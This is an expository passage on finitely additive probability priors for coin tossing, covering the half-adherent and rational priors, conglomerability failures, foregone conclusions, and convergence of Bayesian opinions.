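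If we delete n₀ from A, the colours swap except on finitely many numbers, which have probability 0. A red probability of 0.7 becomes 0.3, so exactly one of the two sets belongs to 𝒮. When the red probability is exactly 1/2, Lauwers uses a different deletion to get the same result. Every infinite set therefore has an infinite subset such that exactly one of the two belongs to 𝒮. Set theorists call such a collection *non-Ramsey*, and Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that we cannot prove that one exists from the standard axioms without choice. We therefore cannot prove from those axioms that μ exists either.

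Lauwers's earlier note, *The uniform distributions puzzle* (2009), questioned the practical relevance of uniform distributions over the integers for this reason. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* argues from a similar result, about computability, that agents with bounded powers cannot have merely finitely additive degrees of belief. Miranda, de Cooman and Quaeghebeur respond more constructively in *Finitely additive extensions of distribution functions and moment sequences* by working with the lowest and highest probabilities across all the finitely additive extensions. These bounds can be calculated even when no single extension can be written down.

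The difficulty is less serious for coin tossing because the lottery enters through θ, and forecasts involve only certain smooth averages over θ. The choice of ultrafilter does not affect these averages for the priors constructed below.

### The Yosida–Hewitt decomposition

Countable additivity can fail for part of a probability and hold for the rest. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide how to choose an integer. After heads, she chooses 1, 2, 3, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and after tails she uses the infinite lottery. The individual integers then have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, which sum to 1/2, and the other half of the probability is not assigned to any particular integer.

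Yosida and Hewitt (1952), in *Finitely additive measures*, showed that every finitely additive probability ν is the sum of a countably additive measure and a *purely finitely additive* one, in exactly one way. Either part may be zero, and neither needs to have total 1. A measure is purely finitely additive if the only countably additive measure less than or equal to it on every set is zero. The infinite lottery is purely finitely additive because it gives each integer probability 0. Any countably additive measure that never exceeded it would also give each integer 0, and would therefore give the set of all integers 0.

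A probability is merely finitely additive if its purely finitely additive part is not zero. In the coin example, the countably additive and purely finitely additive parts each have total weight 1/2. *Weak ergodic theorem for Markov chains without invariant countably additive measures* (2018) notes that a purely finitely additive measure assigns zero to every finite set. The converse fails, since the uniform prior over θ also assigns zero to every finite set but is countably additive.

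### Adherent mass

To turn the lottery into a prior, let ticket k stand for θ = 1/(k + 1). The possible values of θ are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each with probability 0. Only the first 99 tickets give a θ of 0.01 or more, so θ is below 0.01 with probability 1. The same argument works for any positive bound, so a forecaster with this prior is certain that θ is positive and, for each positive number, certain that θ is smaller.

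This is adherent mass, in de Finetti's term, like the mass around θ = 1/2 in the earlier example. For a prior ν and a point c, the mass that adheres to c from the right is the limit of

ν(c < θ < c + ε)

as ε shrinks to 0. The mass that adheres from the left is the corresponding limit for the intervals just below c. Neither includes the probability of c itself. Under countable additivity both limits are always zero, because the intervals from c to c + 1, c + 1/2, c + 1/3, … (without their end points) have no point in common, and countable additivity makes the probabilities of such a shrinking sequence go to zero. Adherent mass therefore always belongs to the purely finitely additive part of the prior.

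Many different priors can have the same amount of mass adhering to a point. For example, the mass could adhere to 0 along the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … or along a sequence of irrational numbers. *Weak ergodic theorem for Markov chains without invariant countably additive measures* shows that, near a single point, there are more purely finitely additive probabilities taking only the values 0 and 1 than there are real numbers.

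Adherent mass can also arise from ordinary finite problems. In *Predictive distributions that mimic frequencies over a restricted subdomain*, Lad and Sanfilippo (2019) consider a beekeeper who inspects 100 hives for new queen cells. If the proportion with queen cells is between 25 and 60 percent, he uses that proportion as his probability that the next hive has them. When Lad and Sanfilippo extend this policy to 100,000 hives, the probability for the total number of hives with queen cells concentrates near two counts, 24 and 99,961 out of 100,001. With more hives, the lower peak stays at 24 and the upper one stays 40 short of the total. As proportions, the peaks tend to 0 and 1 without reaching them, so in the limit all the probability adheres to the two ends of the interval.

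### How to find the countably additive counterpart

Coin flips cannot be used to tell whether the prior puts probability at a point or only arbitrarily close to it. This is because the probability of any string of flips is the average, under the prior, of a continuous function of θ, and the function's values near a point are almost the same as its value at the point.

Finite additivity is enough to calculate such an average. We can cut the interval from 0 to 1 into finitely many pieces, each so short that the function varies by less than some small δ on it. We then multiply the prior probability of each piece by a value the function takes there, and add up the products. The sum is within δ of the average, and we can make δ as small as we like. The only prior probabilities this calculation uses are those of intervals.

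A theorem of the Hungarian mathematician Frigyes Riesz does the rest. It covers any rule that assigns an average to every continuous function on the interval, provided that the rule is linear and never gives a negative average to a function without negative values. NTNU's *The Riesz-Markov-Kakutani theorem*, a set of lecture notes, states the simplest case, in which exactly one countably additive measure reproduces all these averages. For the averages under a finitely additive prior ν, this measure is the countably additive counterpart μ. It is given by

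μ(θ ≤ x) = the limit of ν(θ ≤ x + ε) as ε shrinks to 0

for every x below 1. In particular, the counterpart's probability for a single point c is the sum of the probability that ν gives to c and the masses that adhere to c from the left and the right. All three end up on the point.

The forecasts also restrict which finitely additive priors could have produced them. A formula in de Cooman's account implies that the prior probability of a set of values of θ can be anything from μ(interior) to μ(closure). The interior consists of the points that have an interval around them inside the set, and the closure consists of the set and every point it comes arbitrarily close to. For an interval whose end points have probability 0 under μ, the two bounds are equal. So anyone who forecasts by Laplace's rule must give probability 1/5 to θ being between 0.4 and 0.6, whether or not they accept countable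 additivity.

At the other extreme, the bounds for the set of rational numbers are 0 and 1 whatever the forecasts are, because the set contains no interval and comes arbitrarily close to every point. Miranda, de Cooman and Quaeghebeur (2008), in *The moment problem for finitely additive probabilities*, conclude that every consistent set of string probabilities is compatible with uncountably many finitely additive priors.

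### The half-adherent prior

Suppose a forecaster gives half of her probability to the uniform prior and uses the lottery to spread the other half over θ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, so that it adheres to 0. In this *half-adherent prior*, the uniform half is the countably additive part and the adherent half is the purely finitely additive part.

Under the uniform prior, the probability of n tails in a row is 1/(n + 1). Under the adherent half it is the generalised limit of (1 − 1/(k + 1))ⁿ as k grows, which is 1. So her probability of n tails in a row is

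1/2 · 1/(n + 1) + 1/2 · 1 = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)).

For n tails followed by a head, the adherent half contributes nothing, since the probability of a head under θ = 1/(k + 1) tends to 0. The uniform half contributes

1/2 · 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

Dividing this by the probability of n tails gives her forecast:

P(heads next | n tails and no heads) = 1/(n + 2)².

This is the square of the forecast by Laplace's rule, which is 1/(n + 2) after n tails. One factor is Laplace's forecast under the uniform half of the prior, and the other is the weight that half still has after n tails.

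| Tails so far, with no heads | Laplace's probability of a head | Half-adherent probability of a head | Posterior weight of the adherent half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/144 | 11/12 |
| 98 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 99/100 |

A single head reduces the weight of the adherent half of the forecaster's prior to zero, however many tails came before it. From then on, her forecasts follow Laplace's rule of succession. If the first ten tosses are tails and the eleventh is heads, her probability of heads on the twelfth rises from 1/144 to 2/13.

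The countably additive counterpart spreads half of the probability uniformly and puts the other half on θ = 0. A forecaster with this prior thinks there is an even chance that the coin can never land heads. He assigns every string the same probability as she does. Every entry in the table is also the same, but the last column now gives the probability that θ = 0.

They disagree about whether a head will ever come. Her probability of a head within the first N tosses is

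1 − (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)) = N/(2(N + 1)),

which is 5/11 for ten tosses, just under 0.4996 for 1,000 tosses, and below 1/2 for every N. Suppose that, for infinitary events too, she treats the tosses as a mixture of ordinary coins. Any coin with positive θ falls heads sooner or later with probability 1, and she is certain that θ is positive. So she is certain that a head will come, though she never gives a probability as high as 1/2 to its coming by any particular toss. Her probabilities of the first head on toss 1, 2, 3, … are 1/4, 1/12, 1/24, …, with sum 1/2. His are the same, but for him the remaining 1/2 is the probability that no head ever comes.

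This bears on the old complaint about Laplace's rule and universal laws. After ten tails, the half-adherent prior gives a probability of about 92 percent to tails on every toss up to the 1,000th, against 1 percent under the uniform prior. For any longer finite run of tails, the half-adherent prior's probability stays above 11/12. Someone with this prior still gives probability zero to the law that the coin always falls tails. A person can therefore be confident that a law will hold over any finite stretch, and become more confident with evidence, while giving the law itself probability zero.

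Khan and colleagues use the same device on sequences of tosses, without going through θ. Part of their probability comes from a lottery that picks the toss on which the only head will appear, where each toss has probability zero of being picked. In the countably additive "companion measure", that part is a point mass on the sequence of all tails. Again, the two measures give every finite string event the same probability.

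At least three opinions therefore give every finite run of tails probability 1. Someone might be certain that no head will come, that exactly one will, or, with a prior wholly adherent to 0, that infinitely many will. All three opinions are exchangeable, since the lottery gives each toss probability zero and rearranging finitely many tosses does not change it.

Khan and colleagues also show how to translate posteriors for infinitary events into countably additive ones. For each event, they adjust only whether it includes the sequence of all tails. The adjusted event has the same posterior under the companion measure as the original event under the finitely additive one. For example, "a head appears" becomes "a head appears or none does", which is always true. This explains why the finitely additive posterior probability that a head will appear remains 1 after any number of tails.

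### The rational prior

Countable additivity can also fail without adherence to a point. For each N, take the uniform distribution on the fractions 1/N, 2/N, …, N/N. The *rational prior* assigns each set of values of θ the generalised limit, as N → ∞, of its probabilities under these distributions.

At every stage θ is rational, so the limiting probability that θ is rational is 1. A single rational number has probability at most 1/N at stage N, so its limiting probability is 0. Because there are only countably many rational numbers, the prior violates countable additivity in the same way as the lottery. It is also purely finitely additive, meaning that the only countably additive measure that never exceeds it is the zero measure. Such a measure must give zero to each rational number, hence to all of them together, and zero to the set of irrational numbers because the prior does.

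But no mass adheres to any point, because short intervals have small probabilities. The number of fractions in an interval differs from N times the interval's length by at most one, so in the limit the probability of an interval equals its length. The countably additive counterpart is the uniform prior.

The rational prior gives each finite string of tosses the same probability as Laplace's calculation. At stage N, the probability of a particular string with k heads in n tosses is the average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over the N fractions. That average is a Riemann sum, which approximates an integral with thin rectangles, and it converges to the integral in Laplace's calculation as N grows. For two heads in a row, it is 0.385 with ten fractions and about 0.3338 with 1,000, and the limit is 1/3. A forecaster with the rational prior therefore follows Laplace's rule of succession exactly. After seven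 heads in ten tosses, for example, she gives heads a probability of 8/12.

Two people can agree on every forecast even though one is certain that θ is rational and the other that it is irrational. If both treat the tosses as mixtures of ordinary coins, they also disagree about whether the limiting frequency of heads is rational. The choice of ultrafilter adds further opinions that don't affect the forecasts. If the set {10, 100, 1000, …} is large, the forecaster is certain that θ has a terminating decimal expansion, and if {3, 9, 27, …} is large, she is certain that it doesn't. No tosses could support one of these convictions over the other.

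The rational prior concentrates all its probability on a set of length zero, but a prior can share its peculiarity without doing so. Hensgen (1994), in *An example concerning the Yosida-Hewitt decomposition of finitely additive measures*, describes a purely finitely additive probability that gives zero to every set of length zero and gives every bounded continuous function the same average as the uniform prior.

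A small change to the rational prior produces an example. At stage N, replace each fraction by a tiny interval around it, keep the total length of the intervals below 1/2ᴺ, and spread the probability evenly over them. Sets of length zero then have probability zero at every stage, and so also in the limit. But for each m, the limit gives probability one to the union of the intervals from stage m onwards, whose total length is less than 2/2ᵐ. A countably additive measure that never exceeds the limiting probability must therefore put all its mass on the intersection of these unions. The intersection has length zero, so its limiting probability is zero, and the measure must be zero too.

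### Bets with and without a deadline

For a coin, then, a finitely additive prior and its countably additive counterpart never give different forecasts about finitely many further tosses after data of positive probability. (After data of probability zero, Bayes's formula gives 0/0, which settles nothing.)

A forecaster with the half-adherent prior and one with its counterpart also put the same price on any bet that a fixed number of tosses will settle. Both value a ticket that pays 1 if a head comes up within a million tosses at just under 1/2. If the ticket has no deadline, it is worth 1 to the first forecaster and 1/2 to the second. After a million tails in a row, this ticket is still worth 1 to the first but only about one millionth to the second.

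## When conditional probabilities fail to average out

The forecaster with the half-adherent prior is certain that a head will eventually come. She also knows that the first head, whichever toss it comes on, will reduce the probability of the adherent half of her prior to 0. So although she gives that half probability 1/2 today, she is already certain that its probability will fall to 0.

### Weighted averages

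A probability P is *conglomerable* in a finite or infinite partition H₁, H₂, H₃, … if, for every event E, P(E) lies between the infimum and supremum of the conditional probabilities P(E | H₁), P(E | H₂), …. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, state the same condition for random quantities, with expectations in place of probabilities.

In a finite partition with m cells, every probability satisfies this condition:

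P(E) = P(E and H₁) + … + P(E and Hₘ)
= P(E | H₁)P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₘ)P(Hₘ).

The weights P(H₁), …, P(Hₘ) sum to 1, so P(E) is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities and cannot lie outside their range. The physicist E. T. Jaynes remarks in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* that this property may seem too trivial to deserve a name. If the partition is countably infinite and P is countably additive, the same argument holds with infinite sums.

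The first n tosses of a coin have only 2ⁿ possible results, so forecasts based on them always average to the unconditional forecast, even without countable additivity. For example, the half-adherent prior gives heads a probability of 1/4 on each of the first two tosses. The probability of heads on the second toss becomes 2/3 after a head on the first and 1/9 after a tail, and the average is 1/4 · 2/3 + 3/4 · 1/9 = 1/4.

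Conditional probabilities also average out over an infinite partition whenever the probabilities of its cells sum to 1, because the total probability of the cells beyond the m-th then shrinks to zero as m grows. Averaging can fail only if the cell probabilities sum to less than 1.

### Waiting for the first head

Let D be the set {1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …}, over which the lottery spreads the adherent half of the prior. The uniform half gives D probability zero, so the forecaster assigns probability 1/2 to θ being in D. Let E be the event "θ is in D and a head eventually appears". She is certain that a head will appear, so E also has probability 1/2.

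Now partition the possibilities by the toss on which the first head comes, with one more cell for "never". The first head comes on toss n with probability 1/(2n(n + 1)), to which, as before, the adherent half of the prior contributes nothing. Therefore

P(E | first head on toss n) = 0 / [1/(2n(n + 1))] = 0

for every n. In the last cell E is impossible, because it requires a head. So E has probability 1/2 overall and probability 0 in every cell.

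This result does not occur when the number of tosses is fixed in advance. After n tosses, the forecaster's probability for D will be (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all were tails and 0 otherwise. She gives n tails a probability of (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), so her expected probability for D is the product of these two numbers, which is exactly 1/2. But if she keeps tossing until a head comes, she expects her probability for D to rise for a while, perhaps to 99 percent after 98 tails, and she is certain that it will then fall to 0, though she cannot say when.

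Her countably additive counterpart gives θ = 0 probability 1/2, and a head would refute that opinion just as completely. But he also gives probability 1/2 to a head never appearing, and conditional on that, θ = 0 has probability 1. His conditional probabilities for θ = 0 therefore average to 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 1 = 1/2, which equals his prior probability.

The probabilist Lester Dubins found a simpler example with the same structure, which Schervish and colleagues reproduce. It is essentially the earlier case in which a fair coin decides how to choose an integer, with the infinite lottery used after tails. The probability of tails is 1/2 before the integer is announced and 0 afterwards, whichever integer it is. This is because the lottery gives every integer probability 0, while the method used after heads gives every integer positive probability.

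A finite example shows why the forecaster's conditional probabilities for D can fail to average to her prior probability of 1/2. Suppose the adherent half of the prior is spread evenly over only the first 1,000 members of D. If the first toss is heads, her probability for D falls from 1/2 to about 1 percent. If the first head comes on toss 1,000, her probability for D rises above 99 percent, because a first head that late is very unlikely under the uniform half. Her probability for D falls when the first head comes early and rises when it comes late, and the average is 1/2. If the adherent half is spread over the first million members instead, the dates that strongly favour D come much later, and if it is spread over infinitely many, there are no such dates.

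### Foregone conclusions

In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) ask when a Bayesian can design an experiment that is certain to raise her probability for a hypothesis. She cannot if her current probability is the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible result, because an average cannot be lower than every number in it. They show that she sometimes can if her probabilities are merely finitely additive.

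The half-adherent forecaster gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that θ is not in D, yet she is certain that tossing until a head appears will raise this probability to 1. By contrast, a countably additive forecaster who gives a hypothesis probability 1/2 can give at most 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, to the event that its probability ever reaches 0.99. If she gave more, she could stop the experiment when the probability reached 0.99, and her average final probability over the possible outcomes would exceed 1/2.

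This also affects decisions. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation if the decision-maker conditions on it. Kadane and colleagues point out that a Bayesian whose prior is only finitely additive might pay to avoid such evidence. Suppose the half-adherent forecaster can choose between 0.40 for certain and a ticket that pays 1 if θ is in D. She values the ticket at 0.50, so she would choose it now. If she first had to watch the coin until a head came, she would certainly take the 0.40 instead. She therefore now values not watching at 0.10.

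### Two draws from the infinite lottery

Conglomerability can also fail in a way that depends on which of two quantities is learned first. Suppose two exchangeable draws are made from the fair lottery over the positive integers, and learning either number leaves the forecaster's opinion about the other unchanged. If the first number is 7, the second is larger with probability 1, because the numbers from 1 to 7 together have probability zero. The same is true for any other first number.

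But exchangeability gives "the second is larger" and "the first is larger" the same probability, and they cannot both happen, so each has probability at most 1/2. The event "the second is larger" has probability 1 given each value of the first number, 0 given each value of the second, and at most 1/2 overall. *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1984) attributes an example of this kind to the French mathematician Paul Lévy. Even without exchangeability, any forecaster with these conditional probabilities must violate conglomerability in at least one of the two numbers, because conglomerability in the first requires an overall probability of 1 and conglomerability in the second requires 0.

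This example is in one respect weaker than the first-head example, because its conditional probabilities are additional judgements. Each value of the first number has probability zero, so Bayes's formula gives 0/0. In the first-head example, every date has positive probability, so the formula determines the conditional probabilities.

Jaynes thinks such failures come from passing to an infinite set too soon, and never from correct use of the rules of probability. With 1,000 tickets in each lottery, the second number is larger with probability 0.99 if the first is 10, but with probability 0 if the first is 1,000. The overall probability is 0.4995. As the lottery grows, the probability given any particular first number approaches 1, while the unfavourable first numbers, which are those near the top, increase without limit.

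The answer also depends on how the two lotteries grow. If the second always has ten times as many tickets as the first, the probability that the second number is larger approaches 0.95. Jaynes advises calculating with finite sets and taking limits at the end, which prevents the paradox. But a forecaster who does this never holds a merely finitely additive opinion, so his advice does little to defend such opinions.

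The same problem can arise for some direct methods of predicting real-valued data. Under Bruce Hill's A₍ₙ₎ rule, the next observation is equally likely to fall into each of the n + 1 gaps that n distinct observations leave on the line. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) notes that this rule is exchangeable and finitely additive but can fail conglomerability, which the paper describes as a minimal requirement for stable sequential conditioning.

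### How far the failure extends

Conglomerability only requires P(E) to lie within a range, which seems much weaker than requiring it to be an average. Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, proved that the two requirements are equivalent if they apply to all bounded random quantities and not just to one event. A probability is *disintegrable* in a partition if

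P(E) = ∫ P(E | h) dP(h),

where h runs over the cells and the integral may itself be only finitely additive. The half-adherent prior fails this test in the partition by first heads, since the average of zeros is 0 and not 1/2. For some partitions, Dubins also found finitely additive probabilities that no disintegrable probability approximates closely on all events at once.

Schervish and colleagues measured how large the failures can be. Let β be the weight of the purely finitely additive part of P in the Yosida–Hewitt decomposition. Suppose that P(E) exceeds P(E | Hᵢ) by more than b in every cell of a countable partition. Multiplying P(E | Hᵢ) by P(Hᵢ) and adding over the cells gives

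P(E and H₁) + P(E and H₂) + … ≤ P(E) − b.

If we add the probability of "not E" to both sides, the right side is at most 1 − b. The left side is then the total probability of the cells of another countable partition: "not E", "E and H₁", "E and H₂" and so on. The probabilities that the countably additive part of P assigns to these cells sum to its full weight, so the total is at least 1 − β. Hence b is at most β. The same argument applies when P(E) is too low.

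For the half-adherent prior, β is 1/2, so the failure in the first-head example is as large as possible. Schervish and colleagues also proved that every merely finitely additive probability has failures arbitrarily close to β, provided that its events include all countable unions. If the probability takes only finitely many values, they also need a consistency condition on probabilities given events of probability zero. They conclude that failure, "rather than being an aberration is typical". Countable additivity is therefore equivalent to conglomerability in all countable partitions.

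Their construction pairs pieces of E that have almost no probability with much more probable pieces of its complement. The rational prior gives a vivid example, even though its forecasts all follow Laplace's rule. Let E be "at least one of the first 99 tosses is tails", which has probability 0.99. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, …, and let cell i contain two kinds of sequence:

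- those whose first tail comes on toss 99 + i;
- those with a tail in the first 99 tosses and a limiting frequency of heads equal to qᵢ.

All remaining sequences go in cell 1. In each cell, sequences of the first kind have positive probability, while those of the second kind have probability zero because each rational number has probability zero. The remaining sequences also have probability zero, because the forecaster is certain that the limiting frequency is rational. E has probability 0 given any cell, but with more than 99 tosses, P(E) can be as close as we like to 1, which is the value of β for the rational prior.

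Someone with the uniform prior also gives E probability 0 in every cell except the first, but his conditional probabilities do average out to his overall probability of E. He is certain that the limiting frequency is irrational, so nearly all of his probability is in cell 1, where E has a probability above 0.999.

No one could observe which of these cells they are in, because that can require knowing a limiting frequency. The example is therefore less worrying than the first-head example, where finitely many tosses reveal the cell.

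Schervish and colleagues show that, for any finite collection of countable partitions, some merely finitely additive probability is conglomerable in all of them, so a forecaster can avoid failures in those partitions by choosing her probabilities carefully. But a mixture of conglomerable probabilities may not be conglomerable. A forecaster with a wholly adherent prior gives each date of the first head probability zero, so she can satisfy conglomerability by remaining certain that θ is in D whatever the date. The uniform prior is also conglomerable. The half-adherent mixture is not, because only its uniform half gives the dates positive probability, and that half therefore determines all the conditional probabilities. Mixing can also remove a failure, since two probabilities that fail in the same partition can have a mixture that is conglomerable in it.

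### Must infinite partitions bind?

According to *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015), de Finetti discovered these failures in 1930 and did not see them as a reason to require countable additivity. The paper also argues against ruling them out in advance. The disagreement continues in the theory of imprecise probabilities, where a forecaster may give a range instead of a single number. Peter Williams followed de Finetti in not requiring conglomerability, while Peter Walley made it a condition of consistency.

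De Finetti's side can point out that the finite case depends entirely on a weighted average, and that the first-head partition has no such average. The probabilities of the possible dates sum to 1/2, although the forecaster is certain that the first head will come on one of them. Someone who accepts this has already rejected countable additivity, so it would be odd to insist on a property equivalent to it. The forecaster can also make any experiment safe by setting a deadline, as real experimenters do.

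This answers the two-draws example fairly well, but the first-head example is harder to dismiss, because the forecaster there is not combining hypothetical opinions about events of probability zero. She knows she will see a head and that Bayes's formula will then give D probability 0. If she trusts the formula, it is hard to see why she should wait for the head before assigning D that probability.

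She could instead treat P(E | H) as her present attitude to E on the supposition of H, which she need not adopt when she learns H. This removes the foregone conclusion, but Bayesian prediction updates by conditioning after every toss. She would have to explain why she conditions on ten tails but not on ten tails followed by a head.

### Uncountable partitions

Defenders of finite additivity also reply that countable additivity does not prevent problems in partitions with uncountably many cells. The oldest example is the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*. A point falls at random on a globe, with probabilities proportional to area, and someone learns that it lies on a particular meridian, the half circle from pole to pole. The problem is to find the conditional probability that its latitude is between 45° south and 45° north.

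We can answer this by taking a thin slice between that meridian and a neighbouring one. The slice is widest at the equator and narrows towards the poles, so more of its area lies at low latitudes. The density at latitude λ is ½ cos λ, and the answer is sin 45°, or about 0.71. But we could also surround the meridian with a strip of constant width, which shrinks to the same half circle as the slice does. The density is then uniform along the meridian, and the answer is 1/2.

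Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero makes no sense. In his theory, one conditions on a whole system of possible information, and the conditional distribution along a meridian depends on which system the meridian belongs to. De Finetti preferred the uniform distribution along each meridian. Under that choice, the probability that a point lies within 45° of the equator is 1/2 given any meridian, but about 0.71 overall. Conglomerability therefore fails for the partition into meridians, even though the distribution over the globe is countably additive.

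Kolmogorov noted in his defence that two systems of information can disagree in this way only on a set of probability 0. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2001), in *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions*, reply that if one considers enough systems at once, the disagreement can affect a set of probability 1.

They also describe a more surprising problem in Kolmogorov's theory, which makes conditional probabilities average out by definition. A *regular conditional distribution* gives a countably additive probability for each possible state of information, and these must average to the original probability. It is *proper* if it always gives probability 1 to whatever the information has established. For exchangeable coin tosses, a regular conditional distribution can fail to be proper.

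Suppose someone tells the forecaster the entire infinite sequence of tosses, except that finitely many of them may be out of order. She then knows that the true sequence is in a countable set, made up of the announced sequence and its finite rearrangements. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that if her prior is countably additive and gives probability zero to the constant sequences (all heads and all tails), the regular conditional distribution almost surely gives this set probability zero. The announcement affects that distribution only through θ, so the distribution is the ordinary law of independent tosses with that θ. For θ strictly between 0 and 1, this law gives every countable set probability zero.

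Exchangeability suggests treating all the rearrangements alike. That would require a fair lottery over a countably infinite set, which is possible only if probability is finitely but not countably additive. In Dubins's finitely additive theory, conditional probabilities always exist, are always proper, and depend on an event instead of a system of information. Seidenfeld and colleagues report that, for a fair coin, Dubins found a finitely additive extension that is uniform over each set of sequences differing in finitely many tosses, and whose conditional probabilities still average out over the partition into these sets. They leave open whether such extensions exist in general. However, any probability that is finitely but not countably additive must have some countable partition over which its conditional probabilities fail to average out.

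Both theories allow additivity to fail when a partition has enough cells. The usual prior with a density gives every value of θ probability zero, so it violates additivity over uncountable partitions. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) reports a theorem by Seidenfeld and colleagues that, under a few further assumptions, if additivity fails at any size of infinity, conglomerability also fails in some partition no larger than that. A defender of countable additivity therefore needs a reason to require additivity over countable partitions but not over larger ones.

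In coin tossing, any experiment that ends after finitely many tosses produces a finite string, and there are only countably many finite strings. A countably additive forecaster who is certain that an experiment will end therefore knows that her conditional probabilities will average out to her unconditional ones over its possible results. Improper distributions don't threaten this, because, as *0-1 Laws for Regular Conditional Distributions* explains, regular conditional distributions are almost surely proper whenever countably many yes-or-no questions generate the information. The half-adherent forecaster has no such guarantee, even for an experiment as simple as tossing until a head appears.

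## Learning in the long run with and without countable additivity

A forecaster who keeps tossing a coin learns about the next toss if her forecasts approach the observed proportion of heads. She learns about the infinite sequence as a whole if her probability for an infinitary event, such as "the limiting frequency of heads is exactly 1/2", tends to 1 when the event is true and to 0 when it is false. If her probabilities are finitely but not countably additive, she can learn about the next toss just as well, but they can lead her to expect that she will end up certain of something false about the whole sequence.

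### Forecasts that follow the frequency

After n tosses with a proportion f of heads, the likelihood of θ is

[θᶠ(1 − θ)¹⁻ᶠ]ⁿ.

The expression in brackets is largest at θ = f, and raising it to the n-th power increases the ratio of this maximum to its value at any other θ. If 70 percent of the tosses are heads, the likelihood ratio of θ = 0.7 to θ = 0.6 is 1.24 after ten tosses, 8.7 after 100, and about 2.4 billion after 1,000.

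Therefore, if the prior puts any weight close to f, however small, the posterior eventually concentrates near f. For a given margin ε, let w be the prior probability of a short interval very close to f. The posterior probability that θ differs from f by more than ε is then at most cⁿ/w, where c is below 1 and does not depend on n. The forecast for the next toss is the posterior average of θ, so it ends up within about ε of f. This argument requires w to be positive, and since f could lie anywhere, every interval must have positive prior probability. Finitely many short intervals suffice for all values of f, so the same c and w work for every possible record.

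If the proportion of heads tends to a limit, the forecasts tend to the same limit, with no exceptions, not even a set of sequences with probability zero. The forecasts stay close to the proportion even when it has no limit. For example, on the earlier sequence of ever-longer blocks of heads and tails, both swing between 1/3 and 2/3. Under Laplace's rule, the forecast after n tosses differs from the proportion by at most 1/(n + 2).

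A countably additive prior can easily fail the condition. If someone spreads her prior for the chance of heads evenly between 0 and 1/2, her forecasts for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time will approach 1/2. Someone certain that the coin is fair will forecast 1/2 whatever she observes.

Merely finitely additive priors meet the condition as easily as countably additive ones. Forecasts depend only on a prior's countably additive counterpart, which gives weight to every interval exactly when the prior itself does. The half-adherent and rational priors both meet the condition. A prior whose whole mass adheres to 1/2 does not, and neither does its counterpart.

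Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, calls a rule *convergent* if its conjectures tend to the limiting frequency along every sequence that has one. This is a weak requirement, because replacing a convergent rule's first million conjectures with arbitrary numbers leaves the limit unchanged. Nielsen also reports a stronger property, which Cory Juhl introduced in 1994. A convergent rule is *speed-optimal* if any rival that settles within some margin of the limit sooner in one case must settle later in another. Juhl proved that a convergent rule is speed-optimal if observing a head never lowers its conjecture and observing a tail never raises it. Exchangeable forecasts move in this way, so every prior that puts weight on all intervals gives speed-optimal forecasts, whether it is finitely or countably additive.

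### Hypotheses about the whole sequence

For infinitary events, the classical result requires countable additivity. Let A be any event that complements and countable unions can build up from finite string events. If P is countably additive, then with P-probability 1,

P(A | first n tosses) → 1 if A is true, and → 0 if A is false.

In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger (2022) credits this result to Paul Lévy (1937). It is a special case of Joseph Doob's convergence theorem for *martingales*, which are sequences of quantities whose expected next value equals the present one.

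A proof can begin by approximating A with a finite string event C that is very unlikely to differ from A in truth value. For "a head eventually appears", C could be "a head appears within m tosses" for a large m. Let S be the event that A and C differ, and suppose it has probability 0.0001. By the stopping argument that limited foregone conclusions in the previous section, the probability that the posterior for S ever exceeds 0.01 is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. Once the tosses have settled C, the posterior for A differs from the truth value of C by at most the posterior for S. So, with probability at least about 0.99, the posterior for A stays within 0.01 of the truth from then on. Choosing C to approximate A more closely gives smaller errors and a smaller probability of exceptions.

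Countable additivity guarantees that events defined by finite strings can approximate every A. It also justifies the word "ever", since the threshold could be crossed on any of infinitely many tosses.

### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a companion theorem about two forecasters who watch the same tosses. Suppose both have countably additive priors, and the second gives probability zero to every event that the first gives probability zero. Then the second is certain that their posteriors will merge, meaning that the largest difference between them over all events will shrink to zero. If the two give probability zero to exactly the same events, both are certain of this.

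The condition matters even for a coin. Suppose one forecaster has a uniform prior on θ, and a second puts half of her probability on θ = 1/2 and spreads the other half uniformly. Their forecasts for the next toss converge along every sequence. But the first forecaster gives probability zero to a limiting frequency of exactly 1/2, and no data can change that. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the second forecaster's probability for this hypothesis has risen from 0.5 to about 0.96. If the tosses continue like those of a fair coin, the difference between their probabilities for it grows from 1/2 towards 1.

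He is certain that the data will make her opinions converge to his, because every event that she considers impossible is impossible for him too. She, however, gives probability 1/2 to permanent disagreement. In joint work with Rush Stewart, Nielsen argues that rationality does not require people to agree on which events have probability zero, and that when they disagree about this, shared evidence can polarise their opinions.

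### A lone head

Nielsen gives an example in which convergence to the truth fails under finite additivity. In one version, the forecaster gives probability 1/2 to the coin being fair and 1/2 to there being exactly one head, on a toss picked by the infinite lottery. The tosses are exchangeable under her probabilities, and she makes the same forecasts as someone who gives probability 1/2 each to the coin being fair and being two-tailed.

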